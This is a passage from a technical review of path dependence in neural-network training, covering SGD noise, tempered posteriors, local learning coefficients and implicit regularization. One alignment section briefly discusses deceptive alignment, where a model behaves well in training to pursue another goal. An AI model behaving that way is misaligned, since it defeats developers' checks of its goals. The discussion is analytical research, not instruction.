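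They conclude that regularization does more to produce good solutions than people had assumed. Weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) change the prior or the data, and therefore the landscape. Momentum changes neither, yet on its own it removed almost all of the effect of the random labels. At a fixed learning rate, momentum of 0.9 makes steps in a steady direction about ten times as long. Plain SGD at these learning rates therefore stayed at a bad solution that longer steps on the same landscape escaped. This is what one would expect from the reachable-regions claim, but it is hard to reconcile with a tempered posterior for plain SGD, at least within the 350 passes of this experiment.

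Training history also matters when all the labels are correct. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) gave networks a warm start by training them on half of a dataset before training them on all of it. They compared these with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Warm starts could save time for companies that regularly receive new data, but on CIFAR-10 they lowered the validation accuracy of ResNet18 from 56.2% to 51.7% with SGD and from 78.0% to 74.4% with Adam. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, accuracy with Adam fell from 41.4% to 35.0%. A few passes through the first half were enough to lower accuracy. The drop was much smaller for logistic regression, whose loss is convex and so has no separate basins to get stuck in.

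Ash and Adams also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both phases. Some warm-started networks did as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their weights from the first phase. The settings that removed the harm from warm-starting seem to have done so by erasing what the network had learned.

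A remedy that takes less computation is to multiply all the weights by a number below 1 before the second phase and add a little random noise, which Ash and Adams call "shrink and perturb". In a ReLU network without bias terms or batch normalization, the shrinking makes the network less confident without changing any of its classifications. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that modern networks still generalize worse after a warm start, although they generally fit the new data. Combining shrink and perturb with weight decay and data augmentation narrowed the gap to a freshly trained network.

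### Why path dependence might matter for alignment

*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects these questions to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. At the high extreme, the circuits a network forms early vary from run to run, survive to the end and determine the outcome. Predicting which of two solutions training will find then requires working out the order in which the network learns things. At the low extreme, different runs produce much the same model, new circuits often replace old ones, and one could predict the result from a fixed rule such as "the simpler circuit wins".

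The post takes no position on which extreme is closer to the truth, but argues that the answer affects several practical decisions. For example, researchers may be able to check a model's goals only while the model is still fairly simple. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training would probably still be valid at the end, and correcting the model at that stage could have a lasting effect. If path dependence is low, later training could make the check invalid and undo the correction. High path dependence also has disadvantages. Two laboratories that follow nearly the same procedure could end up with models that behave differently, and researchers would find it hard to build a training process that reliably favours a property such as small circuits.

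The post also suggests that the answer affects the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. If training settles the outcome early, it matters whether the model acquires the intended goal before it understands that it is in training.

The post groups together several properties that may not occur together. One is variation between random seeds, which is consistent with either account of training. Sensitivity to a deliberate early change is better evidence, and a discussion below the post shows how one can occur without the other. A commenter trained a small network on toy data with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and removed the penalty after about 100 steps. The resulting boundary between the classes differed from that of a network trained without the penalty, and it persisted for at least 5,000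 further steps.

The commenter pointed out that such an outcome could be extremely rare among ordinary runs and still be easy to cause. An event with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ requires only about 50 bits of selection, which a simple change to the start of training might supply. Another commenter agreed with the facts but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference among the runs that normally occur. The same disagreement applies to random-label pretraining, which no practitioner would do by accident. Such an outcome counts as trajectory-determined in the dispute about the posterior if it lasts, but it may not matter for predicting what an ordinary training run will produce.

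There is also some evidence that different training runs develop in consistent ways. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented that language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) at about the same point in training. Other commenters doubted that one answer would hold for all kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model's behaviour affects the data it later receives, so two histories can lead to different final data. A difference between the models would then not show that the path mattered on a fixed landscape.

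### What a lasting difference could mean

Suppose that a common-relaxation experiment has all its controls and still finds a difference at the end of C. There are three possible explanations.

*Slow mixing* means that the networks are in different basins of the same landscape, and that training would eventually move each one between basins often enough for its history to stop mattering.

*Equivalent solutions.* The networks differ by a symmetry, such as the numbering of their units, that does not affect their outputs.

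*True path dependence.* No amount of further training with the same optimizer and settings would remove the difference.

The simplest way to check whether two networks are equivalent is to compare their outputs, including on unusual inputs. Mutlu's networks disagreed on about 3% of test images, so symmetry cannot be the whole explanation for their differences. It could still account for part of the representation difference, because some symmetries change CKA. In a ReLU network, tripling the weights into a unit and dividing the weights out of it by three leaves the outputs unchanged. If a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, rescaling one of them this way lowers the layer's CKA with the original to 0.78, a representation difference of 0.22.

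Longer training is a weak test for slow mixing. For a Langevin process, the typical time to cross a barrier of height ΔL in average loss grows roughly as exp(nβΔL). With n = 50,000 and β = 1, a barrier of only 0.001 multiplies the time by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Training five times as long, as Mutlu did, offsets only ln 5 ≈ 1.6 of the 50 in that exponent. A difference that fades during longer training supports slow mixing, but one that persists is consistent with either slow mixing or true path dependence.

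Adding noise can be more informative. With squared error, the gradient on one example is the network's error on it times the gradient of the output. When a network fits every example exactly, the gradient is therefore zero on every batch, and SGD stops. It stays at whichever such solution it reaches first, even if a path without any barrier leads to another. This is true path dependence, but it arises because the noise disappears, not because of a barrier in the landscape. If weak added noise makes networks with the two histories converge, the cause was probably a lack of noise, whereas if they converge only under strong noise, a barrier is more likely.

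The kind of noise matters because some kinds change the objective. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) studies SGD with a small random error added to each label at every step, so the noise persists even when the network fits the data. Ordinary SGD stays at a bad global minimum if it starts there, but SGD with label noise can leave it. Damian and colleagues prove that label noise also penalizes sharp solutions. For small learning rates, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and its strength depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the label errors. A network that escapes may therefore be minimizing a new objective rather than mixing on the old one. Langevin noise avoids this problem because it keeps the original loss as the objective.

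The remaining test is to reheat both networks and then cool them. The experimenter raises the learning rate or the added noise during C until networks with opposite histories are no further apart than twins and show no consistent difference, then lowers it on the same schedule for all. If the distributions of weights and optimizer state are the same for both histories at the high setting, they must remain the same during cooling, because the next step depends on nothing else. The test measures how far the learning rate or noise must rise for the histories to merge. If they merge while the networks still fit most of the data, slow mixing is a good explanation. If they merge only when the networks have lost nearly everything they learned, reheating is no different from starting again and reveals little about the original difference. The repaired networks of Ash and Adams seem closer to this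 second case.

If the two groups of networks agree after cooling, that would show that the effect of their history is gone, but not that they follow the posterior. Rapid cooling can trap both groups in the same unrepresentative solutions, much as the glass account of grokking proposes. To test whether they do follow the posterior, the experimenter would also have to vary the cooling speed and compare the slowest runs with samples from the posterior.

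Nobody appears to have run all of these tests on one network. Mutlu's network would be a practical choice because it is small and trains quickly on MNIST. Adding twins to the existing 20 pairs would show whether the order of the digits had any effect beyond that of a random seed. Reheating would be worthwhile only if the order did have such an effect.

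## Rewriting the optimizer's influence as a changed landscape

Several of the experiments so far suggest that the optimizer, its settings or the order of the data affect what a network learns. A defender of the landscape account can accept these results and reply that the optimizer only runs at a different temperature (the tempered-posterior claim), reaches only part of the landscape (the reachable-regions claim), or adds a penalty to the loss (the effective-landscape claim). Each reply keeps a landscape theory in altered form, but also gives it more freedom to fit results after the fact.

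### A different temperature

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate settles into a distribution of weights that minimizes

F = U − T S

where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. Among all possible distributions, the one that minimizes F is proportional to exp(−L/T), which is a tempered posterior with a uniform prior and nβ = 1/T.

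The study measures U and estimates S at a range of learning rates. Even if researchers choose T afterwards, the measurements can still contradict the proposal, because suitable temperatures exist only if U is a convex function of S. But this check only compares SGD at different learning rates, whereas a tempered posterior must have a lower F than every other distribution.

Researchers often assume that T is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites work by Fioresi and colleagues that measured a separate temperature for each layer and found that it depends on η and B in a more complicated way. If the layers have different temperatures, no single β describes the network.

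Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested the temperature explanation by taking several short steps on each batch before moving to the next. For small learning rates, this has the same temperature as one step of the combined length. On CIFAR-10, a residual network's best test accuracy across a range of learning rates fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16. If temperature alone set the accuracy, the two methods should have done equally well.

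Smith and colleagues also object that the usual temperature formula assumes batches are drawn independently. In practice, SGD uses each example once per pass through the data, so the batches' errors cancel over the pass, to first order in the learning rate.

### Diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker combine a temperature with a limit on what training can reach. A particle that moves at random in open space travels a typical distance proportional to √t in time t. In porous rock it travels more slowly, because it runs into dead ends and narrow passages. They found that the weights of a network also slow down late in training, and they treat the low-loss weights as the pores. Their argument has four steps:

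1. The LLC λ serves as the dimension of the pore space, since it describes how the volume of low-loss weights scales.
2. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast training explores that space. The volume visited grows as t^(d_s/2).
3. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the typical distance travelled as t^(1/d), with d = 2λ/d_s. Open space has d = 2, and a porous medium has d > 2.
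4. Crossing a distance ξ takes a time proportional to ξ^d, so the effective diffusion coefficient at that scale is D_ξ = ξ²/ξ^d = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

In a region where D_ξ is constant, the long-run distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γ L_n(w) / D_ξ)

where γ is the strength of the loss's pull. This is a tempered posterior with a uniform prior and β = γ/(n D_ξ), so the LLC of a region affects its temperature.

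The result assumes that batches are large, the learning rate is small, the LLC is roughly constant within each region, and a long-run distribution exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that noise could instead keep the weights circulating indefinitely. They also assume that one number can describe diffusion in all directions, but their argument for this is weak. They take the noise to be proportional to (η/B)H, where H is the Hessian, and show that the difference between this noise and noise that is equal in all directions shrinks as η falls or B grows. But the noise itself shrinks just as fast, so if it is 10,000 times as strong in one direction as in another, halving the learning rate leaves that ratio unchanged.

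The formula also doesn't determine how often training reaches each region. Suppose two minima on a line have equal loss and a barrier of height h between them, with diffusion coefficient D₁ on the first side of the peak and D₂ on the second. When there is no net flow, the log density falls by γh/D₁ on the way up and rises by γh/D₂ on the way down. The density at the second minimum is therefore exp(γh(1/D₂ − 1/D₁)) times the density at the first. This factor depends on the barrier height, which the local formula does not contain.

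In their first experiments, Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted the displacement of the weights to a power of time. The fits were good for small language models and image classifiers (r² of 0.98 or more), but they provide little evidence about the LLC. They estimate d_s by setting the slope of the fit equal to d_s/(2λ), so a wrong λ would change d_s but not the fit. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ therefore only requires the slope to be at most 1/2, which would be true of any slow diffusion. In a ResNet18 they fine-tuned, the slope was about 0.004, so ten times as many steps would increase the displacement by only about 1%.

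The second experiment comes closer to comparing SGD with the posterior. The researchers trained a small network from 500 random starts to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After they corrected SGD's distribution with ξ = 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

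That agreement is hard to interpret because they chose ξ by checking how well it made the theory fit the same runs. Raising λ/d_s from 1.5 to 2 doubles D_ξ when ξ = 0.5 but halves it when ξ = 2, so ξ determines whether a higher LLC makes a region hotter or colder. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC. If the chains rarely moved between clusters, the share of samples in each cluster partly reflects these starting points. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that samplers of this kind are not guaranteed to cover the whole posterior.

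Hennick and De Baerdemacker do not claim to cover Adam. In their MNIST experiments, the LLC correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam changes how distance is measured in weight space. A fixed rescaling of the weights would not change λ, because it multiplies all volumes by the same constant. For their suggestion to work, Adam's rescaling would have to grow or shrink without limit near a solution, which is possible because Adam divides by an average of past gradients.

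### Where the noise moves the weights, and where it leaves them

The mechanism that Larsson proposes, in which Langevin noise carries the weights towards more singular solutions, follows from a short calculation. Take the loss x^(2a) y^(2b), which is zero on both axes, and a process near the x-axis. Its y-coordinate changes quickly and settles into the density exp(−βL) for the current x. The average of βL is then 1/(2b), whatever x is. The force along the axis is −β ∂L/∂x = −(2a/x)βL, so its average is

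−(a/b)/x

and β cancels. For x⁴y², this is the push of −2/x described earlier. It is also the slope of the log of the valley's width.

For x²y², the push is −1/x along one axis and −1/y along the other. The process should therefore stop where the axes cross. At that point, λ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1. Weight decay adds a pull towards smaller weights along each set of solutions.

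All of this requires noise of constant strength in every direction and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Larsson notes that the method does not cover a case of particular interest, noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. Such noise vanishes in exactly the directions where the loss is flat.

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, ran SGD on toy losses where the noise has nearly that form. The model predicts Q(w)·x for an input x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights, and the targets are pure noise around zero, so the expected loss is Q² up to constants. Corlouer used up to 10,000 runs per landscape and reports a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20. The λ values in the table follow the convention used so far and are half of Corlouer's.

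| Loss | Competing solutions | Result with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| (w + 1.8)² (w − 1.8)⁴ | λ = 1/2 at −1.8, λ = 1/4 at 1.8 | Almost all runs ended at 1.8 |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | λ = 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/3 at the origin | Runs moved along the line towards the origin, ever more slowly |
| (w + w₀)⁴ (w − w₀)⁶ | λ = 1/4 at −w₀, λ = 1/6 at w₀ | No run left −w₀ for w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | λ = 1/4 on the line and at the origin, with multiplicity 2 at the origin | Runs stopped on the line |

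With enough data, the posterior concentrates at the more singular solution in all four cases. SGD did the same in the first landscape, but perhaps for a different reason. The loss as written in the post has a curvature of 336 at −1.8, above the limit of 2/η = 200 for stable gradient descent. Corlouer found that runs could escape when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and the two minima were both more than about 1.6 from zero. These thresholds are close to the stability limit, since the curvature is 210 for minima at 1.6, and the highest stable learning rate for minima at 1.8 is 2/336, or about 0.006. The match is only suggestive, because the post gives the loss up to a constant factor. Batch size had little effect on the rate of escape, although it should matter as much as the learning rate if the temperature is proportional to η/B.

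The second landscape shows how SGD's noise differs from Langevin noise. Away from the origin, the loss near the line is approximately w₂⁴w₁², the same valley as in Larsson's example. SGD's noise across the valley weakens towards the origin at the same rate as the walls become shallower, so the typical size of w₁ stays the same along the line even as the valley widens. SGD still pushes the weights towards the origin, by an average amount proportional to (η²/B)w₂³ per step. This push fades as the weights approach the origin, while the Langevin push of −2/w₂ grows without limit. Both processes lead to the origin, but only the Langevin process reaches it in finite time.

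Here SGD pushes toward lower curvature across the valley, which is proportional to w₂⁴. The label-noise result of Damian and colleagues predicts this kind of push, so an effective landscape with a penalty on sharpness describes this example better than a tempered posterior does.

In the fourth landscape, the gradient of Q is zero everywhere on the line, so the gradient on every batch is zero too and SGD has no noise there. Once a run reached the line, its distance from the origin stayed constant. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* contrasts this with the posterior, which concentrates at the origin. That concentration is mild, because the origin and the other points on the line have the same λ and differ only in multiplicity. With 5,000 examples and the loss as written, the posterior density on the line is only about 3 times as high at the origin as one unit away, compared with about 18 times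 in the second landscape. The better evidence against posterior sampling is that the runs didn't move along the line at all, although no barrier blocked them.

An optimizer can thus limit which weights it can reach. In *A strong implicit bias in SGD dynamics towards much simpler subnetworks*, Ganguli describes sets of weights that trap SGD once it enters them. For example, if two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients on every batch and stay identical, whereas Langevin noise would separate them at once. These sets contain simpler networks, so the trap can help generalization. But a map of the loss barriers would not show these traps, so anyone who defends the landscape view by appealing to reachable regions has to derive those regions from the update rule.

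Noise sometimes moves the weights along flat sets instead of leaving them stuck there, so one optimizer can move along a connected set of solutions where another would get stuck. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a broad class of symmetries of the loss, gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the flat direction. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion find in *SGD vs GD* that label noise lowers the rank of a two-layer linear network whatever its starting weights, while gradient descent without noise preserves the initial rank.

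### The penalty from finite steps

The third reply is that the optimizer minimizes the loss plus a penalty. Smith and colleagues derive such a penalty from the size of SGD's steps. For full-batch gradient descent, let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at the current weights. Moving continuously downhill for a time η would lead, to second order, to

w − ηg + ½η²Hg

but a single step leads to w − ηg, because it uses the initial gradient throughout. To make the continuous motion end where the step ends, one adds −½ηHg to its velocity. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², this is the same as moving downhill on the modified loss

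L + (η/4)‖g‖²

which *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) had already derived.

With K batches per pass, SGD computes each batch's gradient at weights that the earlier batches have moved. Over one pass, this adds η²H_j g_k for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Every order has a reverse, so averaging over all orders gives half the sum over all pairs of different batches. Continuous motion on the full loss would also include the pairs of each batch with itself. Removing these leaves a penalty on the batch gradients:

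L + (η/4K) Σ_k ‖g_k‖²

The penalty equals (η/4)‖g‖² plus a term that measures how much the gradient varies between batches. When batches are small and their gradients differ widely, the second term dominates and is proportional to η/B.

Smith and colleagues tested this by adding the penalty explicitly and training at a small learning rate, 2⁻⁹. The theory predicts that a penalty with coefficient c should have the same effect as a learning rate of c. On CIFAR-10, the best coefficient and the best learning rate for ordinary training were both 2⁻⁶. The learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy without the penalty, but the two were equal once it was added. This is good evidence that the penalty contributes to the benefit of large learning rates, although powers of two are a coarse grid and the experiment compared only accuracy.

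The expansion fails at large step sizes. For the loss ½Sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, while continuous motion on the modified loss multiplies it by exp(−ηS − ½η²S²). At ηS = 0.2, the factors are 0.800 and 0.803. At ηS = 1.5, the step multiplies x by −0.5 and lands on the other side of the minimum, which continuous downhill motion cannot do. The correction comes from the series for log(1 − ηS), which converges only for ηS < 1. Gradient descent is stable up to ηS = 2, so training can still work at step sizes where the expansion fails. Central flows describe part of the range beyond the expansion's limit.

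For SGD, the derivation also requires ηK to be small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and the best learning rate of 2⁻⁶, ηK is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and say that higher-order terms may matter in practice. Their result also describes only the average position after a pass, taken over all batch orders. It does not give the distribution of individual runs, which is needed to predict how often training reaches each solution.

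The penalty also cannot rank solutions that fit every example exactly, because every batch gradient is zero at those solutions, which makes the penalty zero too. It does not change their LLCs either. With squared error, ‖g_k‖² is at most 2M times the loss on batch k, where M is the largest curvature nearby. The modified loss therefore lies between L and (1 + ηM/2)L, which have the same LLC because multiplying a loss by a constant leaves λ unchanged. If SGD regularly preferred the higher-LLC solution when two solutions both fit exactly, a posterior built on this modified loss could explain the preference only through the constant terms or through which regions training reached.

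*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and RMSProp. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a penalty for the batches SGD actually draws, without averaging over their order.

### Forces that are not gradients

Some motion does not follow the gradient of any loss. Suppose that two weights have the drift

(−x − cy, −y + cx)

and noise of equal strength in both directions. The first part of each component pulls the weights towards the origin, and the part with c turns them around it. A drift can be the gradient of a function only if the derivative of its first component with respect to y equals the derivative of its second with respect to x. Here these are −c and c, so no loss, original or modified, produces this motion unless c = 0.

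Yet with noise as strong as in the Langevin equation, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2) for every c. The rotation moves probability around circles of constant density without compressing or spreading it. The endpoints of long runs are therefore landscape-determined, although the paths are not.

The paths still matter if training stops early. If every run starts at (2, 0) and stops at time 0.5, about 94% of runs have a positive x when c = 0, but only about 6% do when c = 2π, because those runs have made half a turn. Given enough time, both figures approach 50%.

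In SGD, the drift is the gradient of the loss, so any rotation must come from the noise. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, define an implicit potential Φ as minus the temperature times the log of SGD's long-run density. Assuming that this density exists and that the leftover force has zero divergence, they prove that Φ equals the original loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise, the leftover force pushes SGD along the surfaces of constant density, like the rotation above, and the most likely paths are closed loops.

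Φ is too easy to construct to be a good reply to positive results, because it is derived from the distribution it is supposed to explain. But Chaudhari and Soatto say that Φ depends only on the architecture and the data. If so, the same Φ should apply at every learning rate and batch size, which researchers can test.

Their evidence for unequal noise is strong. In small networks on MNIST and CIFAR, the covariance matrix of the gradients had a rank of 0.3% to 2% of its dimension. But unequal noise does not always produce loops. Near a bowl-shaped minimum with constant noise, loops arise only if the principal axes of the noise differ from those of the Hessian. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, which rules out loops. Under that assumption, the weights spread equally far along steep and shallow directions, whereas the posterior is wider along the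 shallow ones.

The evidence for loops is less direct. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes and found slow oscillations in the weights and correlations over long periods, but a slow drift in a run that has not settled could produce both. A more specific test would measure the signed area that pairs of weights sweep out. In a settled process without rotation, the average area is zero because each loop is equally likely in either direction. In the example above, the average is c per unit of time.

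### Predicting runs that were not used in the fit

To keep these replies falsifiable, researchers can fit the effective landscape to some runs and predict others:

1. Define the possible outcomes and the regions in advance, for example the polygons in the network of Chen and colleagues.
2. Derive the form of the effective landscape from the update rule, leaving only a few numbers to fit.
3. Fit these numbers to the outcomes of some optimizers, settings and starting points.
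4. Predict the frequency of each outcome for other optimizers, settings and starting points, and then train the networks.
5. Compare the errors with those of an ordinary tempered posterior, and with those of a simple curve through the data that uses no landscape at all.

Suppose that two solutions, A and B, have equal loss and that A's LLC is lower by 1. If β is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate η, each doubling of η halves the odds of A. If A makes up 50% of runs at η = 0.01 and 33% at η = 0.02, the temperature reply predicts 20% at η = 0.04. It also predicts that doubling the batch size at η = 0.02 brings A back to 50%. With 500 runs per setting, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a result that stayed at 33% would clearly contradict the reply.

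Predictions for new starting points test whether the fitted landscape holds beyond the runs used to construct it. New learning rates and batch sizes test whether the theory correctly describes how the landscape depends on those settings. New optimizers are the hardest test, because a penalty fitted to SGD applies to Muon only if the same derivation covers both. A failed prediction would count against that derivation. A defender could propose another, but it would have to predict new runs correctly.

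Nobody appears to have used a changed landscape to predict how often training finds each of several competing solutions. Smith and colleagues came close. Their theory had already fixed the relation between the penalty coefficient and the learning rate, and the best values of the two matched. But they predicted which setting would give the best accuracy, not which solution training would find. Central flows predict training paths, but not how often each solution appears.

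Hennick and De Baerdemacker could easily extend their experiment by keeping ξ = 0.5, training 500 more networks at a different learning rate and batch size, and predicting the share in each cluster before measuring it. They would also need an estimate of the posterior that does not depend on SGD's solutions, such as SGLD chains that start from random weights and are shown to move between clusters.
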